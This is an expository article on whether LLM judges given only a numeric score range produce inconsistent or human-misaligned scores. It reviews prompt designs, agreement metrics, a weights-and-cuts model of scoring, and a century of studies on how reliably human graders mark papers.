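# LLM judges given only a score range: inconsistent scores and the role of written scoring guidelines

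## How LLM judges are prompted, and the claim about missing guidelines

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare pieces of text. The text is usually the output of another language model, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's reply. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to rank models and to check whether a change to a system has made its answers better or worse.

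LLM judges are attractive mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a human-written reference, which works badly for open-ended questions, where two good answers may have few words in common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested LLM judges on MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. They compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 human experts, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

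Some prompts for LLM judges include a page of scoring criteria, while others give little more than a range of numbers, such as 1 to 10. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, argued that giving only a range makes scores inconsistent and out of line with human judgment, and that written criteria correct both problems. Later experiments testing this argument have had mixed results.

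### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

A judge can score one answer at a time, called pointwise or single-answer grading, or read two answers and pick the better one, called pairwise comparison. Scoring takes fewer judgments. If 20 models answer the same question, a judge needs 20 scores to cover them all, but 190 comparisons to cover every pair. Zheng and colleagues also noted that a judge giving scores may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

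*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work in which pairwise verdicts agreed better with people but relied more on superficial traits such as length and tone. Similarly, in the experiments in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding distracting features to answers flipped pairwise preferences more often than preferences derived from separate scores.

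Scoring responses separately and comparing them side by side can lead to different conclusions, even with the same judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs of responses tied. When shown the same kind of pair side by side, the judge almost always picked one, and its picks improved the choice of answer. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges often named a winner even though their average scores for the two responses barely differed, so a forced choice can overstate the evidence for a difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes such conflicts to the information lost when a judge must express its assessment as one of a few whole numbers.

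The argument about missing guidelines matters most for single scores, because a 7 means little until someone explains what it stands for. A judge can pick the better of two responses without a scale.

### The parts of a judging prompt

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a template with nearly everything a judging prompt can contain. It first states the task, which is to assess a response strictly by the rubric. It then gives the response and the instruction that produced it, followed by a reference answer that deserves full marks.

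The criterion, which is the quality to be judged, comes next. A prompt may only name it ("coherence") or may also define it ("whether each sentence follows from the one before"). Below the criterion, the template has a description of what a response must be like to earn each score from 1 to 5. The output format is written feedback followed by a marked whole number, so a program can find the score without reading the feedback.

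Scoring guidelines, or a rubric, consist of criteria, with or without descriptions of each score level. A range-only prompt gives the task and the score range, but no criteria or descriptions of what each score means. Pure examples are rare, but *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reprints one that Mujadia and colleagues wrote in 2023 for evaluating translations. The prompt describes the model as an experienced evaluator, shows the source sentence and the translation, and ends with "The evaluation score out of 100 is", which the model completes with a number.

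Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, created a graded series of prompts between the two extremes. The qualities they tested included "logicality" in machine-written stories.

- The bare prompt has the judge rate the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good).
- The next prompt adds the heading "Rubrics" with a single word under it, "Logicality", and an instruction to base every decision on the rubric.
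- The full prompt defines logicality as how far the story obeys common sense, and describes all five scores. A 1 is for a story "full of absurd things". A 2 has one or two things that make sense, a 3 roughly makes sense, and a 4 makes sense apart from one or two things. A 5 fits common sense throughout.

Even the bare prompt labels the two ends of the range, so it is slightly richer than a range-only prompt. The full prompt brings in the definition and the level descriptions together, which means that a change in scores at that step cannot be credited to either one alone. (On average the full prompt improved agreement with people only a little.)

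The single-answer grading prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench in 2023 gives the judge more than a score range but less than a full set of scoring guidelines. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and consider six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge gives a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7, or specify how many points a creative answer should lose for a factual mistake. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several dimensions into a single score. Yamauchi and colleagues later adapted this prompt for experiments that needed one without evaluation criteria, so a prompt that names six qualities can still count as having no guidelines.

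Prompts in this style are still in circulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a sample prompt that requests a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, again with no account of the levels. Research prompts from the same year tend to be fuller, though few describe every score:

- *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a prompt for news summaries that includes the text of the criterion but glosses only the ends of its 1 to 5 range, as "very poor" and "excellent".
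- *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) has the same two labels, and adds reference summaries and a list of rules that the judge must follow.
- *Position* (2026), a paper about research on misaligned models, prints a prompt for scoring coherence from 0 to 100 that describes three scores, 0, 50 and 100, and leaves the other 98 to the judge.

### What Liu and colleagues claimed

Liu and colleagues criticized existing LLM judges for "insufficient prompting". They wrote that "the scoring guidelines are absent" and that the prompt supplies only "output spaces" (more often called score ranges), such as 0 to 100. They said this led to "inconsistent and misaligned evaluations", and proposed spelling out the criteria so that people and the model would share one standard. They then had GPT-4 draft criteria from texts that human experts had already scored, and reported closer agreement with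 experts as a result.

The diagnosis is too strong as a description of earlier judges. Two of the evaluators that Liu and colleagues discuss gave the judge more than a score range. They come from *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) and *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The table shows their prompts beside the others.

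| Prompt | Score range | Criterion | Scores with a label or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mujadia and colleagues, reprinted in *When LLMs Struggle* | out of 100 | none | none |
| Kocmi and Federmann, direct scoring | 0 to 100 | none named separately | 0 ("no meaning preserved") and 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar") |
| Kocmi and Federmann, stars | 1 to 5 | none named separately | all five |
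| Wang and colleagues | 0 to 100, or 1 to 5 stars | named and defined | both ends |
| Zheng and colleagues, single-answer grading | 1 to 10 | six qualities named | none |
| Liu and colleagues, summaries, criteria removed | 1 to 5 | one quality named | 1, as the lowest |

Only the prompt by Mujadia and colleagues is strictly range-only. The last row matters for interpreting the 2023 results because they compared a prompt that named a quality with one that also explained how to score it. That comparison did not test a judge given only a score range.

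Liu and colleagues' claim is also broader than the support they cite for it, which is one work, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Lu, Qiu and colleagues compared Kocmi and Federmann's direct scoring prompt with a procedure in which the model first lists the major and minor errors in a translation. A formula then deducts points for each error, with more deducted for major ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a reference translation in the prompt, the judge ranked 86.5% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human experts when it used the direct prompt, and 91.2% when it used the error-listing procedure.

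This is decent evidence that direct scoring could be improved. But the figures measure agreement with people, so they are evidence about whether the scores are "misaligned" and little evidence about whether they are "inconsistent". The improvement also came from a different way of working through the text, with a worked example in the prompt, so it cannot show what effect describing each score would have had.

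Some evidence points the other way. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's separate scores on MT-Bench into preferences, these matched GPT-4's own pairwise choices in 97% of first-turn cases where neither method gave a tie. They inferred that GPT-4 has "a relatively stable internal rubric". The match fell to 70% when ties were counted, so the inference is weaker than the first figure suggests. Still, the diagnosis doesn't account for the possibility that a judge without written guidelines applies a consistent standard of its own, which may not be the one its users have in mind.

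### Consistency and alignment are separate claims

The 2023 argument that range-only prompts make a judge's scores "inconsistent and misaligned" contains two claims. Consistency is the extent to which a judge gives the same text the same score when the run, the wording of the prompt or the score range changes. Alignment is how closely the judge's scores follow those of human graders, either in ranking or in absolute value. Written guidelines might improve either one without improving the other.

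A judge that awarded one point for every 50 words, up to a maximum of 5, would be perfectly consistent, but its scores would be worthless. However the prompt was worded, it would give a 5 to a rambling 250-word answer that was entirely wrong and a 1 to a correct answer of 50 words. A judge can also be inconsistent but right on average, for example if it returns 3, 4 and 5 on three runs for a text that people score at 4.

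LLM judges can easily be made more consistent, but consistency doesn't show that their scores are accurate. Kocmi and Federmann reran one of their judges with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, at zero, and got the same answers again. That repeatability came from the setting and is no evidence that the translations deserved their scores. Zheng and colleagues tested pairwise judging by swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases with the plain prompt and in 77.5% when the prompt included three worked examples. They still kept the plain prompt as their default, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

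Later studies mostly treat the properties separately. Yamauchi and colleagues report separate figures for alignment and consistency. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the validity of a judge's verdicts from their robustness to changes such as the order of the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* divides reliability further into instability between runs, systematic bias, sensitivity to prompt wording and temperature, and disagreement between judge models.

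### The measures

Most studies of alignment report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from 1 for a perfect rising line to −1 for a perfect falling one, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. Suppose people give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but the Pearson correlation is 0.89 because the last score lies off the line through the other three.

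Neither measure detects whether a judge is consistently harsh or generous. If the judge gives those four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1 even though every score is a point too high. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), three LLM judges rated 500 machine translations from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.4's scores were about half a point lower on average than those of the judges from Anthropic and Google. A shift of that size does no harm when a single judge ranks the texts, but it is serious when a text needs a 4 to pass.

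Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human one. It reflects the shift, and for the generous judge it is 1 point. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large misses more weight. If a judge matches the human score on three answers and misses by 4 points on a fourth, the mean absolute error is 1 and the root mean squared error is 2.

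Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement is penalized four times as heavily as a one-point one. The generous judge's kappa is 0.71.

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between graders or noise. It has several versions, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the study names the one it used. The consistency version ignores a constant shift and gives the generous judge 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts the shift and gives 0.77.

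Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement among any number of graders, and Yamauchi and colleagues use it to compare repeated runs of one judge. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same text and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

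Alpha depends on how widely the scores spread. If a judge scores three texts twice and gives 2 and 2, 4 and 4, then 5 and 4, alpha is 0.89. Suppose another judge gives 4 and 4, 4 and 4, then 5 and 4. It has the same one-point inconsistency, but its alpha is 0 because that inconsistency is the only variation in its scores. A low alpha can therefore come from a judge that scores inconsistently or from one that gives almost every text the same score.

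## Why a score range does not determine a score

A request for a score from 1 to 5 lists the possible answers but gives no way to choose among them. To score a text, a judge also needs to know which qualities count, how much each one matters, and how good a text must be to earn each score.

### Qualities, weights and cuts

A simple model makes the gap visible. Give a text a rating xₖ between 0 and 1 on each quality k, and give each quality a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall quality of the text is

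q = Σ wₖxₖ

Cuts divide the line from 0 to 1 into bands, and the score is the number of the band that contains q. Five scores need four cuts. A quality that doesn't count has a weight of 0.

Suppose answer A is accurate but long-winded, and rates 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for concision. Answer B is brief but contains mistakes, and rates 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for concision. A grader who cares mostly about accuracy might weight accuracy 0.8 and concision 0.2. For A, q is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and for B it is 0.58. A grader who wants short answers might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which give 0.48 for A and 0.78 for B. The table shows the resulting scores with evenly spaced cuts (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and with stricter ones (0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95).

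| Weights (accuracy / concision) | Answer | q | Score with even cuts | Score with strict cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | A | 0.78 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | B | 0.58 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | A | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | B | 0.78 | 4 | 3 |

Graders who agree on the answers' accuracy and concision can still give Answer A a 4, a 3 or a 1. Each of those scores complies with an instruction to return a whole number from 1 to 5.

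Differences in cuts are easier to repair than differences in weights. Moving the cuts can lower every score or give two texts the same score, but it cannot give the text with the lower q a higher score than the other. If a judge differs from its users only in its cuts, they can often correct for this by relabelling its scores, for example by reading its 3 as a 4. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two texts, which relabelling cannot undo. A beats B when accuracy has a weight above 0.6 and loses when the weight is below 0.6.

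Researchers who study tests and questionnaires have long used models with cuts of this kind. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted one of them, the graded response model, to the scores of seven LLM judges. It gives the probability that a text receives a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the underlying quality of the text, βₖ is the cut for score k, and α measures how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of a cut. A text exactly at the cut clears it half the time. With α = 4, a text half a unit above the cut clears it 88% of the time. Choi and colleagues point out that models use the same 5-point scale differently. One may return all five scores while another returns only 3, 4 and 5. In these terms, the second judge's lowest cuts are below the quality of every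 text in the sample.

A related model in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* has a single severity term for each judge, which moves all of that judge's cuts by the same amount. This term is a convenient summary, but it can miss part of the difference between judges. In the table, the strict grader's lowest cut is 0.3 above the even grader's lowest cut, and its highest is 0.15 above the even grader's highest, so no single shift describes the difference.

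Choi and colleagues also found signs that some judges differ from people in more than where they place the cutoffs between scores. When the judges scored the coherence of summaries, the estimated quality of the texts rose with the human score for every judge, though at different rates. When they scored the visual quality of edited images, the estimated quality sometimes levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Choi and colleagues interpret the summary result as a difference of scale, which rescaling might partly correct, and the image result as a sign that the judges were measuring something else. Even on the language tasks, correlations with human scores were only about 0.2 to 0.5, so rescaling alone is unlikely to close the gap.

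### Disagreement between judges and between runs

Liu and colleagues blamed missing guidelines for both misalignment and inconsistency, but the model explains misalignment more directly. If two judges fill in different weights or cuts, they will disagree with each other, and at least one will disagree with the people whose standard it was supposed to apply. Whether a single judge scores consistently depends on whether it fills in the same weights and cuts each time.

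A judge that had learned in training to weight accuracy 0.8 and concision 0.2 would score consistently, but its scores would not suit a user who preferred short answers. A second judge might use those weights on half of its runs and 0.3 and 0.7 on the rest. With even cuts, it would give A a 4 on half of its runs and a 3 on the others, so two runs would agree only half the time. Guidelines that stated the weights would improve both judges' scores, but only the second judge's would become more consistent.

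Scores can also vary when nothing is missing from the guidelines, so inconsistency is weak evidence of missing guidelines. Suppose the weights and the even cuts are fixed, but the judge's estimate of q has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Answer A, at q = 0.78, is just below the cut at 0.8, so it gets a 5 instead of a 4 on about a third of runs, and two runs agree only 55% of the time. A text at q = 0.70, in the middle of the band, gets a different score on about one run in twenty, and two runs agree 91% of the time. The judge is equally noisy in both cases, but the second text is farther from the nearest cut.

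Averaging many runs reduces this kind of noise. A's average would settle near 4.3, which correctly places it towards the top of its band. But averaging cannot correct the weights, so if a judge overvalues concision, its averaged scores will be more consistent but still wrong.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that judges have stable standards of their own. In the study, 21 LLM judges compared the responses in 50,013 pairs, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. This figure excludes two judges heavily influenced by response order. In one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over the better response. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a steady answer on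 insight found response A more insightful.

Cao and colleagues then estimated from each judge's choices how much weight it gave to each attribute. Estimates for the same judge from separate parts of the data matched closely, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. Between judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. One version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

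These weights describe the judges' choices and may not correspond to any calculation inside the models. The experiment also used pairwise comparisons, and it tested whether a judge's priorities held across different texts, not whether repeated runs on one text gave the same result. Average agreement on attributes was high, but when two judges chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so some of their disagreement was about the ratings xₖ and not the weights.

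*The Coin Flip Judge?* similarly describes judges as "individually consistent yet mutually inconsistent". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another. They agreed fairly well about whether a response to a prompt about violence was a refusal, which is easy to observe. Agreement was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity, which leaves much more to each judge's interpretation.

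Some evidence also suggests that judges fill gaps in their instructions inconsistently. Choi and colleagues made trivial changes to judging prompts, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and calculated an index of how much the judges' use of the scores changed. More detailed instructions usually lowered the index. When GPT-4o judged how engaging a dialogue was, the index fell from 0.52 to 0.16, although for understandability it rose from 0.16 to 0.21. This suggests that incidental wording had determined some of what the shorter instructions left open.

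Criticizing a judge for disagreeing with people also assumes that people share a standard. Two careful graders could give answer A a 4 and a 3 for the reasons in the table, and a judge could not match both. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when many of its items have more than one correct rating. They distinguish real differences in how graders interpret a task from inattention, and from the arbitrary choices graders make when they find two ratings reasonable but may give only one. A person who thinks both "yes" and "no" are defensible answers to "Is this toxic?" still has to pick one, and the data look the same as if that person had been certain.

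Allowing for more than one acceptable rating can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The model that common validation methods ranked first performed 34% worse than the one they selected with a method that allowed for several acceptable ratings. Some apparent misalignment may therefore come from gaps in the human graders' instructions.

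### Whether a rubric settles the score

Adding a list of criteria to the score range specifies only which qualities count. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that such a list often does not determine which response is better, even when everyone agrees on how each response does on each criterion.

In one example, the question is how to get to a campus. Response A gives two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and each response passes the two that the other fails. If the two criteria A passes have weights of 0.35 each and the two B passes have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric permits both sets of weights, so it does not determine which response wins.

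Pan and colleagues turn this into a test that calculates the difference in q between the two responses for every set of weights the rubric allows. If the difference always has the same sign, the rubric determines a winner. If it can be positive or negative, any verdict depends on a premise that the judge has added.

The test can be applied to the accurate but wordy answer A and the brief but faulty answer B. A is ahead by 0.4 on accuracy and behind by 0.6 on concision, so if accuracy has weight w and concision has weight 1 − w, A's lead is 0.4w − 0.6(1 − w), or w − 0.6. A rubric that only ranks accuracy above concision allows any w above 0.5. A's lead could then be anything from about −0.1 to 0.4, so either answer could win. A rule that accuracy counts at least twice as much as concision would make A the winner. But assigning a score takes more information than choosing a winner. Under the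 same rule, A's q could still lie anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, which is a 4 or a 5 with even cuts.

The argument is weaker against rubrics that describe each level in full. If a 4 means "accurate throughout but longer than necessary" and a 3 means "short and clear but contains a mistake", A scores higher than B without anyone stating a weight. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a weighted sum cannot represent every sensible rule. A veto, such as a rule that no answer with a dangerous error may score above 1, has to be handled separately.

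#### What judges do when criteria conflict

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test how models handle these conflicts. It uses simple tasks, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, and five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. In the most controlled version, the judges saw only a list of which answer was ahead on each criterion, not the answers themselves. They could name a winner only if one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on something, they had to return "underdetermined". They were explicitly told not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

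Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, correctly judged all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 ties. On the 1,345 pairs with conflicts, they still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels of the two answers. Across the six models, there were 577 cases where a model chose the same answer as the winner before and after the swap. In every one, that answer was ahead on more criteria, which is consistent with the majority rule that the prompt had banned.

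Many other choices changed when the order of the answers was swapped. GLM-4-9B, the worst performer, picked the same answer both times in 176 of the conflicts, but in 766 it picked whichever answer came first. The same model can therefore settle the same open question by a consistent rule in some cases and by the order of the answers in others.

This part of the audit mostly concerns failure to follow instructions, because the prompt said how to handle a conflict. Reasoning largely solved that problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

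A prompt that leaves the trade-off open is closer to ordinary use. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, the actual text of 200 pairs with conflicts, each in both orders. The model was allowed to answer "underdetermined" and did so in 220 of the 400 cases, but it named a winner in 176. In 119 of those 176, it gave no reason for putting one criterion ahead of another. It chose more often when the count was more lopsided, naming a winner in 23 of the 24 cases where the criteria split 4 to 1 and in 8 of the 148 where they split 1 to 1. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 cases. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

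Counting criteria is arguably a fair reading of a list that gives no weights. Many people would do the same, and Pan and colleagues accept equal weighting as legitimate if the judge declares it. But the result then depends on how the rubric divides up the criteria. In the campus example, the count is 2 to 2. Merging "names two travel options" and "mentions travel cost" into one criterion would make B win 2 to 1, with no change to either response.

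Declaring a range of weights can settle some of these conflicts. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 human comparisons of chatbots, each with four criteria and an overall winner. A rule that decided only the cases without conflicts covered 78.0% of the comparisons. Allowing each criterion a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and naming a winner only if all such weights gave the same result, raised the coverage only to 80.5%. The added cases were harder. Where the human judge had an overall preference, the added decisions contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original ones.

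#### When people rate the same quality differently

One of Pan and colleagues' tests used only human judgments, from the MultiPref dataset. Four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the rule for cases without conflicts, choosing the response that was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and checked the choice against one person's overall preference. When the rule used that person's own ratings of the three criteria, it picked the wrong response in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6%. When it used the average ratings of the other three people, it was wrong in 780 of the same comparisons, or 28.8%.

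The error rate rose because people rated the individual criteria differently. Averaging did not cause the increase, since using the ratings of just one other person, on a slightly smaller set of comparisons, still raised the error rate from 0.6% to 29.9%. Weights cannot explain it either, because a response that is ahead on some criteria and behind on none wins under any positive weights. In the model, the disagreement is in xₖ, so neither weights nor cuts will fix it.

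The 0.6% figure probably overstates how consistent people are, because the same person gave both the ratings and the overall preference and may have adjusted one to fit the other. Helpfulness is also hard to separate from overall quality. Still, a grader that follows a rubric's logic perfectly can evidently reach a different verdict from the person whose judgment it is meant to reproduce.

People also seem to weight criteria differently, although the evidence is thin. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs with conflicting criteria where all four people agreed on which response was better on each criterion. In seven of these pairs, people still preferred opposite responses overall. GPT-6.1-sol judged the same 23 pairs under the explicit rule and named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts. In those 16 attempts it followed the rule, because its ratings on the criteria differed from the four people's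 and showed no conflict.

This seems to conflict with the broad agreement on attributes that Cao and colleagues found. Seven people in their human study also agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons. But that study covered only 23 hand-picked cases, and many of the attributes, such as specificity, were much narrower than helpfulness. Their LLM judges also agreed least on some of the qualities that mattered most, including factual accuracy. If graders disagree about helpfulness mainly because it is broad, replacing it with several narrower criteria would improve agreement more than giving it an exact weight.

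## What happened when human graders were given a scale and no criteria

About a century before LLM judges existed, education researchers studied how teachers graded when given only a score range. They sent copies of the same school paper to many teachers, asked each for a mark out of 100, and compared the marks.

### One paper, many markers

The best-known experiments are by Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott. In 1912 they sent the same two English papers to 200 American high schools and analysed 142 responses. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, reports that the marks spanned 37 points on one paper and 44 on the other. The student's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it.

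A range depends only on the highest and lowest marks, so it overstates the typical disagreement. The probable error, which is the distance from the middle within which half of the marks fall, is a better guide. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) reports a probable error of 4.0 points for one English paper and 4.8 for the other.

Marks varied more in mathematics, even though right answers might be expected to limit disagreement. When 138 teachers marked a geometry paper in 1913, the probable error was 7.5 points. If the marks followed a bell curve, about one teacher in ten was more than 18 points from the middle. Marks for a single geometry answer varied about as widely as marks for the whole paper. A third experiment, with 122 history teachers, had a probable error of 7.7 points.

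According to ASCD's *Are Grades Reliable?*, Starch and Elliott asked the mathematics teachers to "grade them". Each teacher had to decide how many points to take off for, say, a small mistake in an otherwise sound proof. Teachers had one fixed point on the scale, their school's pass mark. It was 70 for 51 of the English teachers and 75 for the other 91, but the two groups gave similar median marks, so they don't seem to have based their marks on it.

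In a smaller study in 1913, Starch tried to separate the causes of disagreement among ten instructors who marked ten freshman English exams. As Brookhart and colleagues summarise it, the total probable error was 5.4 points. Starch attributed 2.1 points to the different values instructors placed on elements such as content and form, 1.0 to differences in their general standards, and 2.2 to their inability to tell apart papers of nearly equal merit. These causes correspond to weights, cuts and noise in the model of weights and cuts. The split is approximate, since the sample was small and independent errors don't normally add up this simply. Guidelines can state the weights and cuts, but they are less likely to help a grader separate two papers that are almost equally good.

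Some early researchers thought teachers were more reliable than this. In 1930 Shriner had 25 English teachers and 25 algebra teachers mark 25 exams each. The median correlation between one teacher's marks and the average marks was 0.917 in English and 0.946 in algebra. These figures overstate how closely individual teachers agreed, because a correlation ignores constant differences in severity and an average is more stable than one teacher's marks. In a 1928 study by Lauterbach, marks for the same paper varied widely but teachers still ranked the papers reliably. Disagreement of that kind is mostly about where the cutoffs between marks should be, and relabelling the marks could correct much of it. However, Brookhart and Guskey note in *Reliability in Grading and Grading Scales* that Starch and Elliott's English teachers in 1912 also disagreed about the order of the two papers.

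### Fifty-three readers and nine grades

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study for the Educational Testing Service, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) recruited a more varied group than schoolteachers, who share a profession and much of their training. The 53 readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Each sorted 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades. The researchers gave them no common standards because the aim was to reveal the differences of opinion in "uncontrolled grading".

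Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and none received fewer than five. With 53 readers, a single unusual reader can add a grade to a paper's count, so the correlations between readers are more informative. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about 10% of the variation in another's.

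Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. They found five "schools of thought", each of which mainly rewarded one quality: ideas, form, mechanics such as spelling and punctuation, wording, or "flavor", meaning style and personality. The schools seem to have differed in how much weight they gave each quality. But more than half of the variation in grades was random or came from preferences peculiar to one reader, so a rule that settled the dispute between the schools would still have left much of the disagreement.

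Profession explained less than one might expect. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

The readers also had enough in common to make their average grades stable. Given a typical correlation of 0.31 between two readers, the average grades from 53 readers should correlate at about 0.96 with the averages from another 53 similar readers. That makes the average a stable target for an LLM judge, though it may not match any one person's standard. A judge that perfectly copied one reader would correlate at only about 0.31 with a typical colleague of that reader.

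Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), an earlier study at the same organization, found less division. It analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays and found considerable general agreement, with three weak groupings that might have been due to chance. The five schools found in 1961 may therefore partly reflect that study's deliberately mixed panel.

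### Described examples and rubrics

One early remedy was a coarser scale. In 1915 Starch had 12 teachers grade 24 school compositions, and reduced their average variability from 4.2 points to 2.8 by converting the marks to five categories. He also forced the grades into a bell curve, which removes differences in how severely the teachers graded, so the smaller number of categories doesn't explain the whole reduction.

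A coarser scale still doesn't define what each grade means. According to *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning*, a lack of clear, shared definitions encourages people to use the categories in their own ways. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed solving this problem in ratings of people at work by attaching examples of behaviour to points on the scale. These are now known as behaviourally anchored rating scales. A low point on a reliability scale might read "could be expected to miss a deadline without warning anyone".

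Smith and Kendall developed the method with nurses. One group lists the qualities that matter and writes examples of good, acceptable and poor behaviour for each. A second group receives the examples in mixed order and decides which quality each one illustrates. Examples are dropped if the second group assigns them to a different quality from the first. Raters then place the remaining examples on the scale, and only those whose position they closely agree on become anchors. The first filter tests whether people understand the qualities in the same way, and the second tests whether they agree about the levels. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) used the approach for engineers, with factor analysis to break a broad quality into separate components.

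In education, the equivalent is a rubric that describes each level. Diederich produced an analytical scale for student essays in 1966, and Haswell's *Paul B. Diederich?* discusses it alongside the factor study. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) found that rubrics can lead graders to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways.

The most influential review, *The use of scoring rubrics* by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby (2007), covered 75 studies. It concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are topic-specific and analytic, meaning that each criterion gets a separate score. It also recommended example answers, grader training, or both. It did not find that a rubric alone makes scores a valid measure of what the task is meant to test.

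With a holistic rubric, the alternative to an analytic one, graders make a single overall judgment. HEQCO (2020), an Ontario higher education agency, recommends analytic rubrics for identifying individual students' strengths and needs, and describes holistic ones as easier and cheaper for large-scale assessment. Its guidance draws partly on Jonsson and Svingby.

#### When a rubric was not enough

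Brimi repeated the 1912 experiment with teachers from one American school district who had all trained for at least two days in the same criteria, which covered seven defined qualities, including ideas, organization and word choice. The teachers then marked one student essay. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it marks from 50 to 96. Ten gave the essay an A and six failed it. The 46-point range was wider than either of the 1912 ranges, even though there were about half as many markers.

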